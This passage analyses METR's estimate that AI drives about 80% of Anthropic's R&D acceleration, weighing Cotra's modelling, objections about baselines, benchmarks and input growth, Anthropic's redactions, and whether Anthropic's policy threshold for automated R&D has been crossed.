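METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is subjective and has substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress or of the research work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure AI's share of the research work.

Let the earlier rate of progress be 1 and the present rate 2. The increase is 1, of which AI contributes 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would progress at a rate of 1.2, so AI accounts for 0.8/2, or 40%, of present progress.

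This calculation adds the causes together. If they multiply instead, AI could account for a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else for a factor of 1.15, because 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Under either method, AI alone less than doubles the pace.

The estimate also applies only to October 2026, not to the whole year since the acceleration began. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the slope has stayed about the same since then, those other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. This could happen if, for example, a new training method gave large gains at first and smaller ones later. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check this account.

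### Can twelvefold and twofold both be right?

Cotra argues that doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Her argument treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements, which let a developer get more from the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth:

0.5 (compute) + 0.5 (algorithms) = 1

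If compute keeps growing at the old rate and algorithms used to contribute half of the total growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the rate of improvement is:

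rate = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as faster research uses up the easy ones, and estimates a speed-up for researchers of perhaps 10 times, which she notes is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls. By this she means that each researcher would have to think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Giving each researcher a team of ten would not be equivalent, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one.

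The agreement between the two numbers offers limited reassurance, because the result depends heavily on the inputs. If Anthropic's acceleration is 1.4, algorithms that used to supply half of the growth now have to supply 0.9 instead of 0.5, or 1.8 times as much. That takes 1.8², or about 3.2, times the labour. An acceleration of 1.9 would take 7.8 times the labour. Labour may also matter more than experiment compute. If its exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes 4.8 times the labour instead of 9.

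Cotra's argument shows how a high self-reported uplift could be compatible with a company-wide figure of 2. It cannot confirm the polls, because she starts from METR's estimate and adds assumptions that nobody has tested at Anthropic.

### Objections to the estimate

The index mostly covers well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and METR limits its conclusion to these tasks. As with the time horizon, training on such tasks may make models improve faster on them than in general. Naam makes this criticism of benchmark-based measures, but he uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the kind of detail about real work that OpenAI has. METR accepts that the focus on verifiable tasks could make its estimate too high, but it also cites evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects.

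A low starting rate would also exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, a recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45. METR lists an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Its estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included is consistent with this explanation, although METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

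*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous writer still updates, gives a specific reason for a slow start. On Epoch AI's index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore roughly doubled once, and the same change in training, made later, may explain Anthropic's doubling. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's.

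This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, but it fits less well with the slopes above. If the indices were on one scale, the slope of a company merely catching up would approach OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, whereas Anthropic's rose from 15 to 29. However, AECI is Anthropic's own version of the index, and nostalgebraist finds the two companies' slopes much closer on Epoch AI's version. Scoring both companies' unreleased models on one index would be a better test.

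The rise could also combine a one-time jump with a smaller change in slope. If a company that usually gains 15 points a year releases one much larger model that adds 8 points at once, it gains 23 points that year. That looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration, but the company gains only 15 points the next year. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but it will take more time to tell this mixed explanation from a full doubling.

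The economists Imas and Garicano object that growing inputs may explain much of the rise. METR's public finding excludes faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers, buy more computing power for experiments or pay for better data. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR reviewed Anthropic's headcount and compute figures, and says non-AI factors are another reason its estimate could be too high. It judges that these factors account for only about a fifth of the current acceleration, but readers cannot repeat that calculation.

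The public cannot repeat METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

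Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would provide a "roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods but a weaker one for withholding aggregate measures that would let outsiders test the 80% figure, although some aggregates might reveal where the gains come from. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without publishing anything sensitive.

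### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold amounts to two years of progress in one year. According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version of the policy, the threshold's second condition, that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up, excludes speed-ups caused by faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said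 the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, believes Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

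Part of the dispute is about measurement. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the main estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baselines also differ. METR compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's.

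The second condition can also be read in two ways. If AI must account for the entire doubling, METR's figures fall short, because removing the other causes leaves a factor of roughly 1.7. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a total speed-up of 2, its 80% share is enough. Cotra's description of the policy fits the second reading better, since it requires a plausible attribution rather than an isolated effect.

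The rule also has to cover uncertain evidence. If the estimated acceleration has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that waits for strong evidence of an acceleration above 2 would not act, while a company that acts unless it has strong evidence of an acceleration below 2 would already have acted. Anthropic's policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic does not have to wait for a full year of data.
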